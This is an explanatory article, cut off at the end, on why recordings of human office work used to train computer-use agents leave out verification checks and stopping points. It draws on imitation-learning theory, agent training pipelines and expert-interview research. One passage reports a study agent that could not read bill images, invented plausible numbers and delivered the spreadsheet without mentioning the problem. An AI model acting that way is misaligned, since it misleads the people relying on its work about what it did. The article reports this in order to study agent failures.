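# Recovering the checks and stopping points that recordings of human work leave out

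## How recorded work becomes training data, and where the checks drop out

Computer-use agents are programs that operate a computer much as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Developers train them partly on recordings of people doing office work. These recordings show what people did with the mouse and keyboard, but much less of what they looked at before going ahead, and usually nothing of what they would have done if something had looked wrong.

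A clerk who pays suppliers' invoices opens an invoice, types the amount and account number into a payment form, and presses "pay". Just before pressing it, the clerk glances from the bank details on the invoice to those in the company's supplier file, which is open in the other half of the screen. This comparison would catch a genuine-looking invoice that a fraudster has sent with a different account number. If somebody records 200 of these payments and the details match every time, the recording contains only "open, type, pay", repeated 200 times. An agent that copies it faithfully may pay a forged invoice just as it would a real one.

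A recording like this is a demonstration, a record of a person doing a task that developers use to train or instruct an agent. The clerk's comparison is a check, an act that gathers information to decide whether the work goes on. A glance at the clock also gathers information, but it is not a check because the payment does not depend on it. A stopping point is a condition under which the expert would finish, abort, or pause to ask someone. The clerk finishes when the bank confirms the transfer, aborts if the invoice turns out to be a duplicate, and pauses to phone the supplier if the account numbers differ.

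The simplest way to train on demonstrations is behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from the recording so far. Write I for the task instruction, s for the successive states of the screen and a for the actions. Training then raises the probability

P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ)

that the model assigns to each action the person really took. The comparison by eye is not one of the aᵢ, so the model gets no practice at it. The supplier file may well be somewhere in sᵢ, as pixels, but nothing in the record marks it as something to read.

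Companies also keep event logs, which are tables where each row lists a case, an activity and a time, such as "invoice 4417, payment released, 10:42". An event log is less detailed than a screen recording, and it too can be missing steps that happened.

Recordings of computer work have become valuable enough for a large employer to collect them from its own staff. In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that logs employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. The company argued that its models need "real examples of how people actually use" computers. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026), drawing on the BBC, reports a staff petition against the tool with more than 1,500 signatures and a memo that let employees pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Later in June Meta paused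 the whole programme after sensitive data had become visible across the company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). By mid-September it had suspended the programme (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). The dispute was about privacy, but the clerk's 200 payments also give a reason to doubt that keystrokes and clicks contain enough to teach the work.

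### Three ways to lose a check

The clerk's comparison is a silent check, meaning that it leaves no event in the recording. A log of keystrokes and clicks contains no trace of it. Screen video would at least show that both documents were visible, and an eye tracker might show where the clerk looked.

Other checks are recorded as events, but the recording doesn't show their purpose. Suppose the clerk closes the supplier file, starts on the payment form, and then reopens the file. The clerk could be comparing the account numbers a second time, but could just as easily have forgotten the supplier's postcode or clicked on the wrong window. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) found the same ambiguity in the 48 sessions of professional work they recorded for *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* Workers kept going back to the task instructions, particularly in long tasks. The researchers suggest that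 people either cannot hold every detail in memory or want to be sure what the next step requires before they start it. Making sure of the next step is a check and refreshing one's memory hardly is, but the recording shows the same click for both.

Recordings also leave out the failing branch, which is what the expert would do if a check failed. The clerk would hold the payment and phone the supplier, using the number in the file rather than the one on the invoice. This never happens in 200 matching payments, so no recorder could have captured it.

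These losses need different remedies. Better recording equipment can help capture a glance. Somebody who knows the job has to explain why the file was reopened. Recovering the phone call takes an interview with the clerk, or a recorded session in which an account number really is wrong. A single check can also suffer from more than one loss. The invoice comparison left no trace in the recording, and no mismatch occurred, so an eye tracker alone would capture the look but give the agent no example of how to handle a mismatch.

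### From screen recording to training example

The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released OpenCUA, an open framework, with Moonshot AI and other partners in August 2025. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes the whole process from the recorder to the trained model, so readers can trace where checks are lost at each stage.

The recorder runs in the background on the annotator's own computer. It captures screen video, mouse and keyboard input, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons and text fields on the screen. Little is lost at this stage. If the clerk used this recorder, the video would show the invoice, the supplier file and the two-second pause before the click. It would not show where the clerk was looking or what happened away from the computer.

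A real clerk's session would probably get no further, though. The consent form forbids annotators to record private information, reviewers reject tasks that contain it, and they give the highest sensitivity rating when banking details appear. The 22,625 tasks in the resulting dataset, AgentNet, come from students, annotation companies and a crowdsourcing platform. Annotators chose their own tasks around a list of some 200 applications and websites, and got through roughly ten an hour. These are sensible arrangements for a public dataset. They also mean that the person on the recording probably had little to lose. Somebody who demonstrates how to pay an imaginary supplier has no great reason to compare account numbers, so some checks may be absent before any processing starts. (Meta's 30-minute pauses would have worked in a similar direction, if employees used them for confidential work.)

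A typical task yields thousands of low-level signals, which Wang and colleagues then compress using fixed rules. The finished demonstrations average 18.6 steps. Consecutive key presses become a string of text. The rules treat mouse movement as the lead-up to a click or drag and keep only its start and end points. Scrolls in one direction become a single scroll, with the wheel counts added up.

For most purposes, this compression loses nothing of value. But some people trace a long number with the pointer as they read it, and others scroll down an invoice, stop at the bank details, and scroll on to the total. Compression reduces the tracing to at most a start and an end point, and it can merge the two scrolls into one, which removes the stop at the bank details. Some pointer movements are kept as separate actions, and these make up about 9 percent of all actions on Windows and macOS, but they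 don't show what the person was reading.

Pauses are preserved even less well. The list of possible actions includes "wait", but the published frequencies for 41,428 tasks add up to 100 percent, within rounding, without it on all three operating systems. The time a clerk spends reading does not reach the model as an action.

Each action also needs a screenshot from before it happened. For a mouse click, the software goes back to the start of the mouse movement and searches backwards from there for the last visually distinct frame. It avoids the frame at the moment of the click because the pointer would already be on the button, revealing the answer. This works well for teaching an agent where to click, but it can miss the clerk's check. The screenshot for "pay" shows both account numbers if the invoice and the supplier file were side by side, but not if the clerk opened the file, read it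 and closed it five steps earlier. By default the model is given three screenshots and a short text for each earlier step, so the only record of the comparison might be "Open the supplier file".

After the last action, the software appends a final frame and a termination action, which can be either "success" or "failure". Every demonstration therefore shows when the annotator stopped, but not the condition the annotator was waiting for. A clerk who stops because the bank has confirmed the transfer could leave the same ending as one who stops because the form has closed. The action list also has no action for pausing to ask someone. A clerk could still ask by email, which would be recorded as clicks and typed text, but the list has no way to represent a phone call or a question across the desk. Wang and colleagues list deciding when to stop among the weaknesses of the models they tested in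 2025, though that weakness may have several causes besides the recordings.

### A second look under the redundancy filter

The cleaning stage leaves steps out on purpose. Wang and colleagues do not insist on flawless demonstrations, as earlier projects did, because an agent also has to learn how to recover from errors. They accept mistakes and detours and use a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to find them. This "reflector" compares the screen before and after each step. If it marks the step as incorrect or redundant, it writes down the reason, and training ignores the step. (The pipeline also has the language model write reasoning for the steps that remain.)

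The reflector's prompt gives some indication of whether a visual re-check would get through. *CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that grade computer-use agents, reprints the prompt. The prompt defines a step as redundant if it is unnecessary or unrelated to the task, and its examples are clicks on irrelevant places, opening irrelevant applications, and "unnecessary scrolls".

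A clerk given the instruction "pay invoice 4417" might scroll down to check the bank details and then scroll back up, leaving the screen and the payment form unchanged. The clerk might also open the supplier file, which the instruction does not mention, and copy nothing from it into the payment. A model that follows the prompt could reasonably mark all of these steps as redundant. It could also recognise them as sensible precautions, particularly if the reasoning attached to a step names one. Whether a re-check survives would then depend on how obvious its purpose is from two screenshots. This is an inference from the prompt's wording, not a measured result.

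Lin and colleagues define an action as redundant if the probability that the task succeeds is the same after it as before. Let q be the share of invoices with a forged account number, and let success mean that the money goes to the right account. Before the clerk opens the supplier file, the probability of success is 1 − q. If the numbers match, it rises to 1. The check has raised it by q, so by this definition it was not redundant. But if one invoice in a thousand is forged, the rise is a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody grading the step from screenshots will notice. In the rare session where the numbers differ, the same check saves the whole payment.

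Human graders also have trouble with redundancy. When annotating the benchmark, Lin and colleagues found redundant actions much less harmful than incorrect ones and considerably harder to identify reliably, so they left most of them out. The 346 steps they graded either clearly helped or clearly hurt. The best grading method reaches 81.7 percent precision on those steps, but that figure has little bearing on how often a grader discards a precaution.

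For their own experiments, Lin and colleagues simplified the OpenCUA prompt and made it stricter by adding that a step is redundant if it repeats an earlier one. If the clerk opened a supplier file twice, the second time would very likely be marked redundant under that rule. Another strict prompt in their comparison has the grader judge whether the agent followed an efficient plan with a minimal number of steps. Efficiency is a reasonable goal, and plenty of repeated scrolling is aimless, but a grader who knows only the goal and the screen may not be able to tell an aimless scroll from a check that passed.

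Step-by-step filtering has meanwhile shifted from human recordings to runs by existing agents. *WebSTAR* (2025) describes a pipeline that evaluates each action in these runs and keeps only the correct ones as training data. If the agents no longer perform a check, this kind of filter cannot add it, because it only selects from what the agents did.

### Where checking becomes visible

Wang, Shao and colleagues made their recordings for a different purpose, to compare how people and agents do the same jobs. They hired three freelancers with relevant professional experience for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and let them use any software. Four agent configurations did the same tasks, which gave 64 agent runs to compare with the 48 human sessions.

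Their recorder takes a screenshot only when the worker does something, so reading produces no separate screenshot. Afterwards they merge consecutive key presses and scrolls, and turn two clicks within a tenth of a second into a double click. This shrinks the average human session from 5,831.1 actions to 981.1, a cut of 83.2 percent. Typing presumably accounts for a good part of the cut, and merging a burst of typing into one line of text loses nothing a learner needs. The figure gives a sense of how much the data that researchers analyse differs from the raw signal, but it is not an estimate of how many checks disappeared.

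A further stage uses a language model to help group the actions into named steps. One of the two quality scores measures whether each step is distinct from its neighbours, so repetition lowers the score. Human workflows score 83.8 percent and agent workflows 98.1 percent. Some of that gap could come from bad segmentation, and some from people going back to look at things again, which an accurate description should include.

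Proficient workers in the study often verified intermediate results, sometimes by briefly opening a file to see whether it held a valid image and sometimes by going carefully through a calculation. They did this more when a program had produced the output. A person who runs a script has to open the result to see what is in it, while building a slide by hand lets them check each element as it appears. The study's main text gives no counts for this pattern, so it is best taken as an observation by people who had studied the recordings closely. It fits with the measured result that workers who handed whole tasks to AI tools were 17.7 percent slower than those who used no AI. The researchers attribute part of the delay to verifying, debugging and correcting the tools' output.

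If the observation is right, recordings show the fewest checks where the interface makes checking easiest. The invoice clerk, for example, has both account numbers in view and can compare them at a glance. The agents in the study instead used programs for nearly everything, at a rate of 93.8 percent, even for design tasks. An agent might learn the sequence "open, type, pay" from the clerk's recordings and carry it out with a script. The script would need an explicit comparison in place of the clerk's glance, but the recordings contain no example of one.

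Most agents in the study did check their own outputs, for instance by testing whether a file existed after they had created it. But their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the human workers', and in some failures the agent carried on when it should have stopped. One agent had to extract data from images of bills but could not read them. Instead of stopping to ask for better scans, as a clerk should, it made up plausible numbers and delivered a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem.

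The researchers then gave the agent a human workflow for the same task as an example. This time it viewed the bills one by one, extracted the data from each, and solved the task correctly. This is a single case, and the same remedy did little for a data-analysis task in which the agent could not navigate the files. Still, the human workflow did get the agent to look at the bills. Looking in that task meant opening a bill, which leaves an event in the recording, unlike the clerk's glance from one half of the screen to the other.

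## Why copying successful work cannot teach a check that never failed

Behavioural cloning fits a model to the demonstrator's recorded actions. For discrete actions such as clicks, a common measure of the fit is the log loss, and minimising it amounts to maximising the likelihood of what the demonstrator did, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues explain in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). Call the model's rule for choosing actions a policy, π. Training then looks for the policy with the highest value of

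L(π) = Σ log π(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over every recorded action in every demonstration.

The invoice clerk could be following either of two policies, "look, then pay if the details match" or "always pay". The details matched in all 200 recordings, so a clerk following either policy would have pressed "pay" every time. Both policies therefore give the recorded actions a probability of 1 and score L = 0, the maximum. Looking at the details would distinguish the policies, but it left no event in the recordings, so it has no term in the sum. Someone who initially considered the two policies equally likely would still do so after 200 recordings, and more recordings like these would not change that.

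Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability: more data of the same kind never settles which candidate is right. The same problem arises when researchers try to infer an expert's constraints and stopping costs. A recording of a failed check can settle the question quickly. Suppose the clerk holds one payment because the account numbers differ, and each policy takes its preferred action 99 percent of the time, to allow for slips. The careful policy then holds the payment with probability 0.99, and the careless policy does so with probability 0.01. If the recording shows both account numbers, this one session multiplies the odds in favor of the careful policy by 99.

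### Waiting for a mismatch

If one invoice in 1,000 has the wrong account number and the cases are independent, the chance that 200 recordings contain no mismatch is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. A 95 percent chance of at least one mismatch requires 2,995 recordings, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05. At the AgentNet annotators' pace of roughly ten tasks an hour, the clerk would need about 300 hours to make those recordings, and they might contain only one example.

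Even when the dataset contains mismatches, ignoring them barely increases a model's loss. A policy that never looks at the bank details and pays with probability 0.999 has an average log loss of only about 0.008 per payment (in natural-log units), compared with zero for a policy that predicts the clerk perfectly. Slightly better guesses about where to click could easily reduce the loss by more than that. A large model with enough data might still learn the difference, but nobody watching the training curve would notice if it didn't.

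Developers often make the problem worse by keeping only successful work. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) describes behavioural cloning on successful expert runs as the common way to train agents that use graphical user interfaces (GUIs). *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the runs come from the agent itself, the usual version is filtered behavioural cloning, which trains on all the successful runs and discards the rest. If success means "invoice 4417 has been paid", the filter discards a payment that the clerk rightly held, because it counts as a failure. A careful clerk never pays on a mismatch, so the filtered data contain no mismatches, and 2,995 recordings teach the check no better than 200.

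Recordings of a careless colleague would do active harm. If the colleague pays a forged invoice and the bank confirms the transfer, the filter keeps the session as a success. If both account numbers were on the screen, that session favours "always pay" by the same 99 to 1. A better definition of success would include correctly held payments and exclude payments on forged invoices, but whoever writes it must already know about the check.

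Good performance also doesn't require discarding whole runs. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that judges each step separately and keeps useful steps even from failed runs. This worked as well as, or better than, training on complete runs that had passed an automatic test of success. Such a filter could keep the clerk's decision to hold the payment if the grader recognised it as a good step. Wu and colleagues also added examples of mistakes and recoveries to the training data. On their harder phone tasks, filtered cloning alone gave a success rate of 14.58 percent. Adding these examples before the online stage raised it to 23.61 percent, and correcting the agent's own failed runs as well raised it to 34.72 percent. The examples were mostly recoveries from the agent's own wrong taps, which are easier to produce than cases involving a forged invoice.

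### When the demonstrator knows more than the learner

So far, both account numbers have been on the recorded screen. Suppose the clerk instead keeps the supplier file on a second monitor that nobody records. Then even a dataset full of mismatches cannot teach the check, because the recorded invoice and form look the same whether the clerk pays the invoice or holds it.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what a learner does in this position. They call the difference between the teacher's policy and the best policy the student can learn by imitation the imitation gap. Write S for the full situation, which the teacher may know, and f(S) for the part of it that the student observes. If the student can represent any policy that depends only on f(S), then perfect imitation gives

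π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(S) | f(S) = o]

The student learns the average of the teacher's behaviour over all the situations that look the same to the student. This is because, within each group of such situations, the teacher's behaviour affects the log loss only through its average, and the loss is smallest when the student's predicted probabilities equal that average.

On average, the clerk with the second monitor pays 999 invoices for every one held. The trained agent would therefore hold one invoice in 1,000 at random, regardless of which are forged, and would pay 99.9 percent of the forged ones. If developers set it to always take the most likely action, it would pay every forged one.

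Weihs and colleagues illustrate the result with a one-dimensional "lighthouse". An agent starts at square 0 on a line that runs from −N to N, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student remembers what it has seen, but it can see only i squares in each direction. Until it comes within i squares of an end, its view is the same wherever the goal is. The teacher steps left in half of these cases and right in the other half, so the student learns to step left or right at random. Once an end comes into view, the student knows where the goal is and heads for it.

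A sensible student would pick a direction, walk until it could see the end, and turn around if the goal wasn't there. With N = 10 and i = 1, this takes 19 steps on average, compared with 10 for the teacher. The imitator wanders for an average of 81 steps before it sees an end, and needs 91 steps in all. Walking to one end to look is a check, which the teacher never demonstrates because it already knows where the goal is.

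The researchers also tested a two-dimensional version, varying how far the teacher and student could see. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther. The largest gaps did not always produce the worst students, so the size of the gap only roughly predicts how poorly a student will do.

In another example from the same paper, the imitator never learns the cautious option. One of four doors needs a ten-symbol code and always gives a reward of 1. The other three open without a code, but one gives 2 and the other two give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and never uses the code, so an imitator without that knowledge picks one of those three at random, for an expected reward of −2/3. The paper's method, ADVISOR, imitates the teacher only where the student could in principle reproduce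 the teacher's choice, and learns from rewards elsewhere. It earned the full reward of 1 in the door task. But it needs a reward signal during training, and a folder of recorded payments doesn't include one.

Sometimes the learner copies an action that depended on the demonstrator's knowledge and repeats it in the wrong place. Osa and colleagues give the example of a person who steps round an obstacle that a robot cannot detect. The robot learns to make the same detour even when there is no obstacle.

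### Putting a price on looking

In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) try to close the gap without a reward signal. In their main example, one of two doors hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. The expert knows where the gold is and opens that door. The learner doesn't know, but can listen first for a penalty of 1. If rewards and penalties are multiplied by γ for each step of delay, a learner that copies the expert's apparently random choice of door gets −45γ on average. A learner that listens once gets 10γ − 1, assuming it always hears correctly. The expert never listens, so the learner can't learn to listen first by copying, however many demonstrations it has.

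Their method begins with inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an expert's choices to the rewards that would explain them. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, and puts a prior distribution on the weights. It also assumes that the expert chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected long-run reward, given the fact hidden from the learner, and α sets how often the expert chooses badly. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution over the weights. If the hidden fact were left out, an expert who took an unpleasant route for lack of a better one might seem to prefer it.

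This gives the learner the expert's goal but not the penalty for listening, because the expert never listened. The researchers therefore supply the penalty as a second prior. They name the states in which the learner may explore and set the reward there to k times the highest possible reward, where k is uncertain but below 1. They then train a policy in a simulator to act on what the learner has found out so far, balancing the penalty for listening again against the risk of opening the wrong door.

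In the tiger experiment, the learner found the gold more often as the average k approached 1, because it listened more. At exactly 1, it could listen forever without opening a door. In a larger maze that the learner saw as an image, the inferred reward alone produced a policy that initially chose a door at random. An intermediate k produced about as much exploration as a hand-written reward, while other values led to too much or too little.

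This method solves the problem, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. Besides the simulator and the known features, the experiments used the true rule for inferring the hidden fact rather than a learned one. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that knowing in advance where exploration is allowed may be a limiting assumption in harder problems. For invoices, somebody would have to list "open the supplier file" as an allowed action, assign it a cost, and build a simulator that includes forgeries. They would then have described most of the check themselves. The method could still work out when the check is worth making. If one invoice in 1,000 is forged and the invoice is for £5,000, checking saves £5 on average, which is probably more than ten seconds of a clerk's time costs.

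### Limiting the teacher to what the student can see

Another way to close the gap is to change the teacher. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) trains a teacher that can use only information available to the student. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles. The teacher can see all the neighbouring squares, while the student sees only the three in front of it and has to turn to see the others. An ordinary teacher doesn't need to turn, so its demonstrations don't teach the student to look around.

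RAIL compresses the teacher's view and the student's view of each moment into two short numerical codes. Training pulls the codes for the same moment together and pushes the codes for different moments apart, so they tend to keep only what both views share. The teacher then learns the task by trial and error from its code alone, and RAIL prevents this learning from altering the codes. Without this restriction, private information leaked back into them, and the student's success rate on the grid task fell from 100 to 18 percent.

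Across three tasks scored by success rate, RAIL students succeeded 100, 100 and 98 percent of the time, compared with 24, 12 and 28 percent for behavioural cloning. The RAIL teachers lost almost no performance, succeeding at least 99 percent of the time. In a control, Mammadov and colleagues gave the student the same information as the teacher. Behavioural cloning and the other baselines matched or came close to the teacher, which is good evidence that missing information had caused the failures.

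RAIL needs a teacher that can relearn the task from rewards, and a record of what both teacher and student saw at each moment. The clerk's 200 existing recordings provide neither. The principle could still guide new recordings of people, though this extrapolates from simulated agents. If the clerk works on the single screen that the agent will have, one window at a time, the clerk has to open the supplier file to compare the numbers, and the recording captures that step.

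### What pauses and prior knowledge can add

The two policies fit the recordings equally well only if the clerk's look leaves no trace in them. If the recording keeps a two-second pause before "pay", then "always pay at once" fits less well, but "wait two seconds, then pay" fits as well as a real comparison. Similarly, an agent trained on sessions where the clerk reopens the supplier file may learn to open the file and then pay regardless of its contents. That habit would still be useful, because the file would at least be on the screen, where the model might notice a difference.

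Whether the model would notice depends partly on what it knew beforehand. If it was trained on large amounts of text, that text probably included many examples of invoice fraud, and the model may already tend to compare bank details. Demonstrations that are equally likely under a policy that checks and one that doesn't give it no reason to lose that tendency. The best objection to a gloomy reading of the argument is that the recordings may leave an existing check intact even though they cannot teach a new one.

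Recordings that don't show the clerk's check leave an agent's tendency to check unchanged only if the agent's own check also produces no output. A model might compare two numbers without producing any output if both are in one screenshot. Otherwise it has to open the file or write out its reasoning, and training can make either output less likely. Suppose an agent would open the supplier file before 10 percent of payments, while the clerk, who has the file on a second monitor, never opens it in 200 recorded payments. The probability that the agent would handle 200 payments without opening the file is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. Training on those recordings would make the agent less likely to check.

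Nobody seems to have tested this directly, by fine-tuning an office agent on demonstrations without checks and then counting how often it still checks. The closest GUI evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who showed models the screen before and after an action and asked whether the action had achieved a stated purpose. Their base model recognised 51.07 percent of the failures before GUI-specific training and 21.55 percent after standard GUI pre-training. Its accuracy on successful actions rose from 74.46 to 94.36 percent, so much of the change was a greater readiness to answer "yes, it worked", which is worrying in an agent that handles payments. However, the pre-training data consisted of exercises such as locating buttons and reading text on screens, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of demonstrations.

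A study of mathematics problems offers a closer parallel to the clerk, although it is further from office work. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language model solved problems both unaided and with a full, correct solution in view. It used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 9 times per answer with the solution in view, compared with 183 times unaided. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. The original model scored 54.79 percent on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Its score fell to 51.04 percent after training on the unaided answers, and to 20.21 percent after training on the answers written with the solution in view.

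Every answer in both sets was correct, so filtering for success could not have prevented the loss. The guided answers were also about one-sixth as long, and some of the damage may come from losing useful working along with the doubts. But the unaided set shows that training on successful work can do little harm if the work still includes the hesitation and re-checking. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) connects such results to the imitation gap. It proves that a student model without access to the reference solution does best by matching the teacher's predictions averaged over the solutions the teacher might have had, much as in the lighthouse example.

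The harm is not universal. Kim and colleagues report that the same kind of training made answers shorter and quickly improved scores in chemistry, where the range of tasks was narrow. The harm appeared when the model faced varied or unfamiliar problems. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) reports a milder effect with a stronger teacher model. Students improved whether or not the teacher saw the solution, but they improved less and reasoned more briefly when it did. An invoice agent could plausibly follow the same pattern, getting faster and better on ordinary invoices but worse on the rare forged one.

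Most doubts turn out to be unnecessary, which makes them easy to train away. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where a reasoning model questioned an earlier step without any visible error. On average, the reasoning had gone wrong in only 24.4 percent of these cases. Yet inserting a question such as "Wait, is that correct?" into failed attempts corrected around 15 percent of them. In the same study, as few as 800 training examples were enough to instil or suppress this habit of questioning earlier steps.

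The loss Wu and colleagues measured was also reversible. When they added verification exercises to the same GUI pre-training, the model recognised 93.53 percent of failed actions, up from 21.55 percent. Existing recordings did not supply the failures these exercises needed, so they took pairs of screens from the recordings and had a language model write one purpose the action had achieved and another it had not.

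## Asking experts: what they leave out and which interview methods bring it back

The clerk knows about the comparison that the 200 recordings leave out, but when asked "How do you pay an invoice?" may well answer "I open it, type in the details and press pay", which adds nothing to the recordings. Skilled people tend to skip their own checks when they describe a job. How much an interviewer can recover depends on why they skip them.

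### Unsaid or unsayable

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, for example, but cannot explain how they recognise it. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, put Polanyi's point more loosely, as a gap between what people can do and what they can readily state. This gap includes things that people could state with some help.

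The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorted tacit knowledge by why it stays tacit. People could put "relational" knowledge into words, but they keep it secret, take it for granted or don't realise they have it. "Somatic" knowledge depends on the body. A physicist can write down how a bicycle stays upright, but reading the equations doesn't teach anyone to ride. People acquire "collective" knowledge only by living in a society. Cycling through traffic, for example, takes a sense of what drivers will tolerate, which differs from city to city.

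In these terms the clerk's comparison is relational. The rule fits into a sentence, and the clerk would probably agree with it as soon as they heard it. The clerk's feeling that an email "doesn't sound like" a certain supplier is harder to pass on. An interviewer might get part of it, such as an odd greeting or an unusual hurry, but the rest may depend on years of dealing with that supplier.

Psychologists attribute much of what experts leave out to practice. After years of repetition, steps that a beginner attends to one by one run together and need little attention, so the expert no longer notices some of them. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, write that experts have "literally lost access" to the decisions they make while working. That may be too strong, because experts can often recall a missing step when asked a good question.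 Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, describes a weather forecaster who told interviewers how she predicted when fog would lift. She looked towards downtown and counted the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. The forecaster could state this rule clearly, though Hoffman doubts that any formal procedure would include it, and a recording of her computer would have missed her look out of the window.

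### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Most of the measurements come from surgery. Sullivan and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, teaching colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers had told them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure again from memory and could add anything they had missed. An interviewer then reviewed the recordings and asked each surgeon about the decisions involved. From these interviews the researchers compiled a list of 26 essential steps and a list of decision points, and scored the filmed teaching against both.

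The surgeons had mentioned 46 to 61 percent of the steps, but explained how to carry out only 26 to 50 percent. They had mentioned 25 to 43 percent of the decision points. (The paper gives the number of decision points as 14 in some places and 16 in others.) The decision points include whether the bowel is clean enough, whether the patient is tolerating the procedure, and how hard one can push without causing harm, so a trainee who had learned only the steps would not know when to stop pushing.

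*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of the cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the neck that opens an airway. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it, interviewed them, and interviewed three more surgeons to build a reference list of 46 items. While teaching, the experts left out an average of 51 percent of the 27 actions, 73 percent of the five decisions, and 71 percent of the 14 items of clinical knowledge. In their interviews, they covered 44 percent of the list before any prompting, and the interviewer's questions raised this to 66 percent.

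In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt into the femoral artery. Those who described it without help left out nearly 70 percent of the necessary decisions. The researchers got a more complete account from a structured interview with one of the ten.

These samples are tiny. With five decisions on the list, a surgeon who remembers one more gains 20 percentage points. A more serious problem is that the researchers built the reference lists from interviews, in the colonoscopy study from interviews with the same three surgeons. Such a list can overstate omissions by treating one surgeon's personal habit as a step the other two left out, and it can understate them because it omits any step that nobody mentions. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that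 other experts might have produced different results and that a single analyst did all the interviewing.

Studies that merge several experts' accounts provide some evidence that omissions aren't limited to one forgetful expert. Yeung, McMillan and colleagues (2017), in *Developing Cognitive Task Analysis–based Educational Videos for Basic Surgical Skills*, recorded and interviewed three surgeons for each of five basic skills, merged their accounts, and had the surgeons review the result. Depending on the skill, each surgeon had left out an average of 27 to 40 percent of the merged list, and only 30 to 48 percent of the steps appeared in all three accounts.

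If the surgeons had forgotten steps independently, omission rates of 27 to 40 percent would imply that all three shared only about 18 to 37 percent of steps. The real overlap was larger, presumably because some steps occur to nearly everyone and others to hardly anyone. If so, the merged lists are probably incomplete as well.

This matters for deciding how many clerks to interview. Suppose each expert has a 27 percent chance of mentioning a particular check, which is the share of decisions that the cricothyrotomy teachers mentioned. The chance that at least one of n independent experts mentions it is

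1 − 0.73ⁿ

or 61 percent for three experts, 85 percent for six and 99 percent for fifteen. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, used six surgeons and sent the merged document back to all of them for revision. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from two societies of endoscopic surgeons, typically calls for more than 15 experts, or enough that further interviews add nothing, and allows three to six months for the work. But if every clerk compares the account numbers without noticing, fifteen clerks may all fail to mention it. The interviewer then needs better questions more than extra clerks.

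### Four ways to ask

Cognitive task analysis is a family of structured interview and observation methods for drawing out the decisions behind skilled work. It includes more than 100 methods, according to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*. Clinical researchers use it widely. Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022) found 80 studies from 13 countries in *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*. Researchers have applied it much less to office work, so using it with a payments clerk involves some guesswork.

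The critical decision method starts from one real incident. In Hoffman's short version, the interviewer asks about the most recent problem, the expert's goals and what the expert did, step by step. Together they build a timeline, which the expert corrects. The interviewer then goes through it again, asking at each entry what information the expert needed, where it came from and what the expert did with it. The full method usually starts from an unusual incident and adds a pass of "what if" questions about how the expert would have acted if things had looked different. Those questions bring out what the expert does when a check fails, such as the phone call that the clerk has never needed to make on camera.

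An interview that starts from an unusual incident doesn't suit a clerk who has never seen a forged invoice. Researchers have adapted the method so that it doesn't need an unusual incident. The interviews in *Gastroscopy for dyspepsia* stick to a recent, routine case, and those in *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* present anaesthesia staff with scenarios built from observations of ordinary operations. Fey and Johnson (2023), in *‘They didn’t do anything wrong! What will I talk about?’*, apply the same principles to discussing good performance with trainees. The clerk's interview could start from yesterday's last payment.

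Applied cognitive task analysis is a simpler package that Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published in 1998. Militello (2026) explains that they designed it for practitioners who had not studied cognitive psychology. Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge* describes its four parts:

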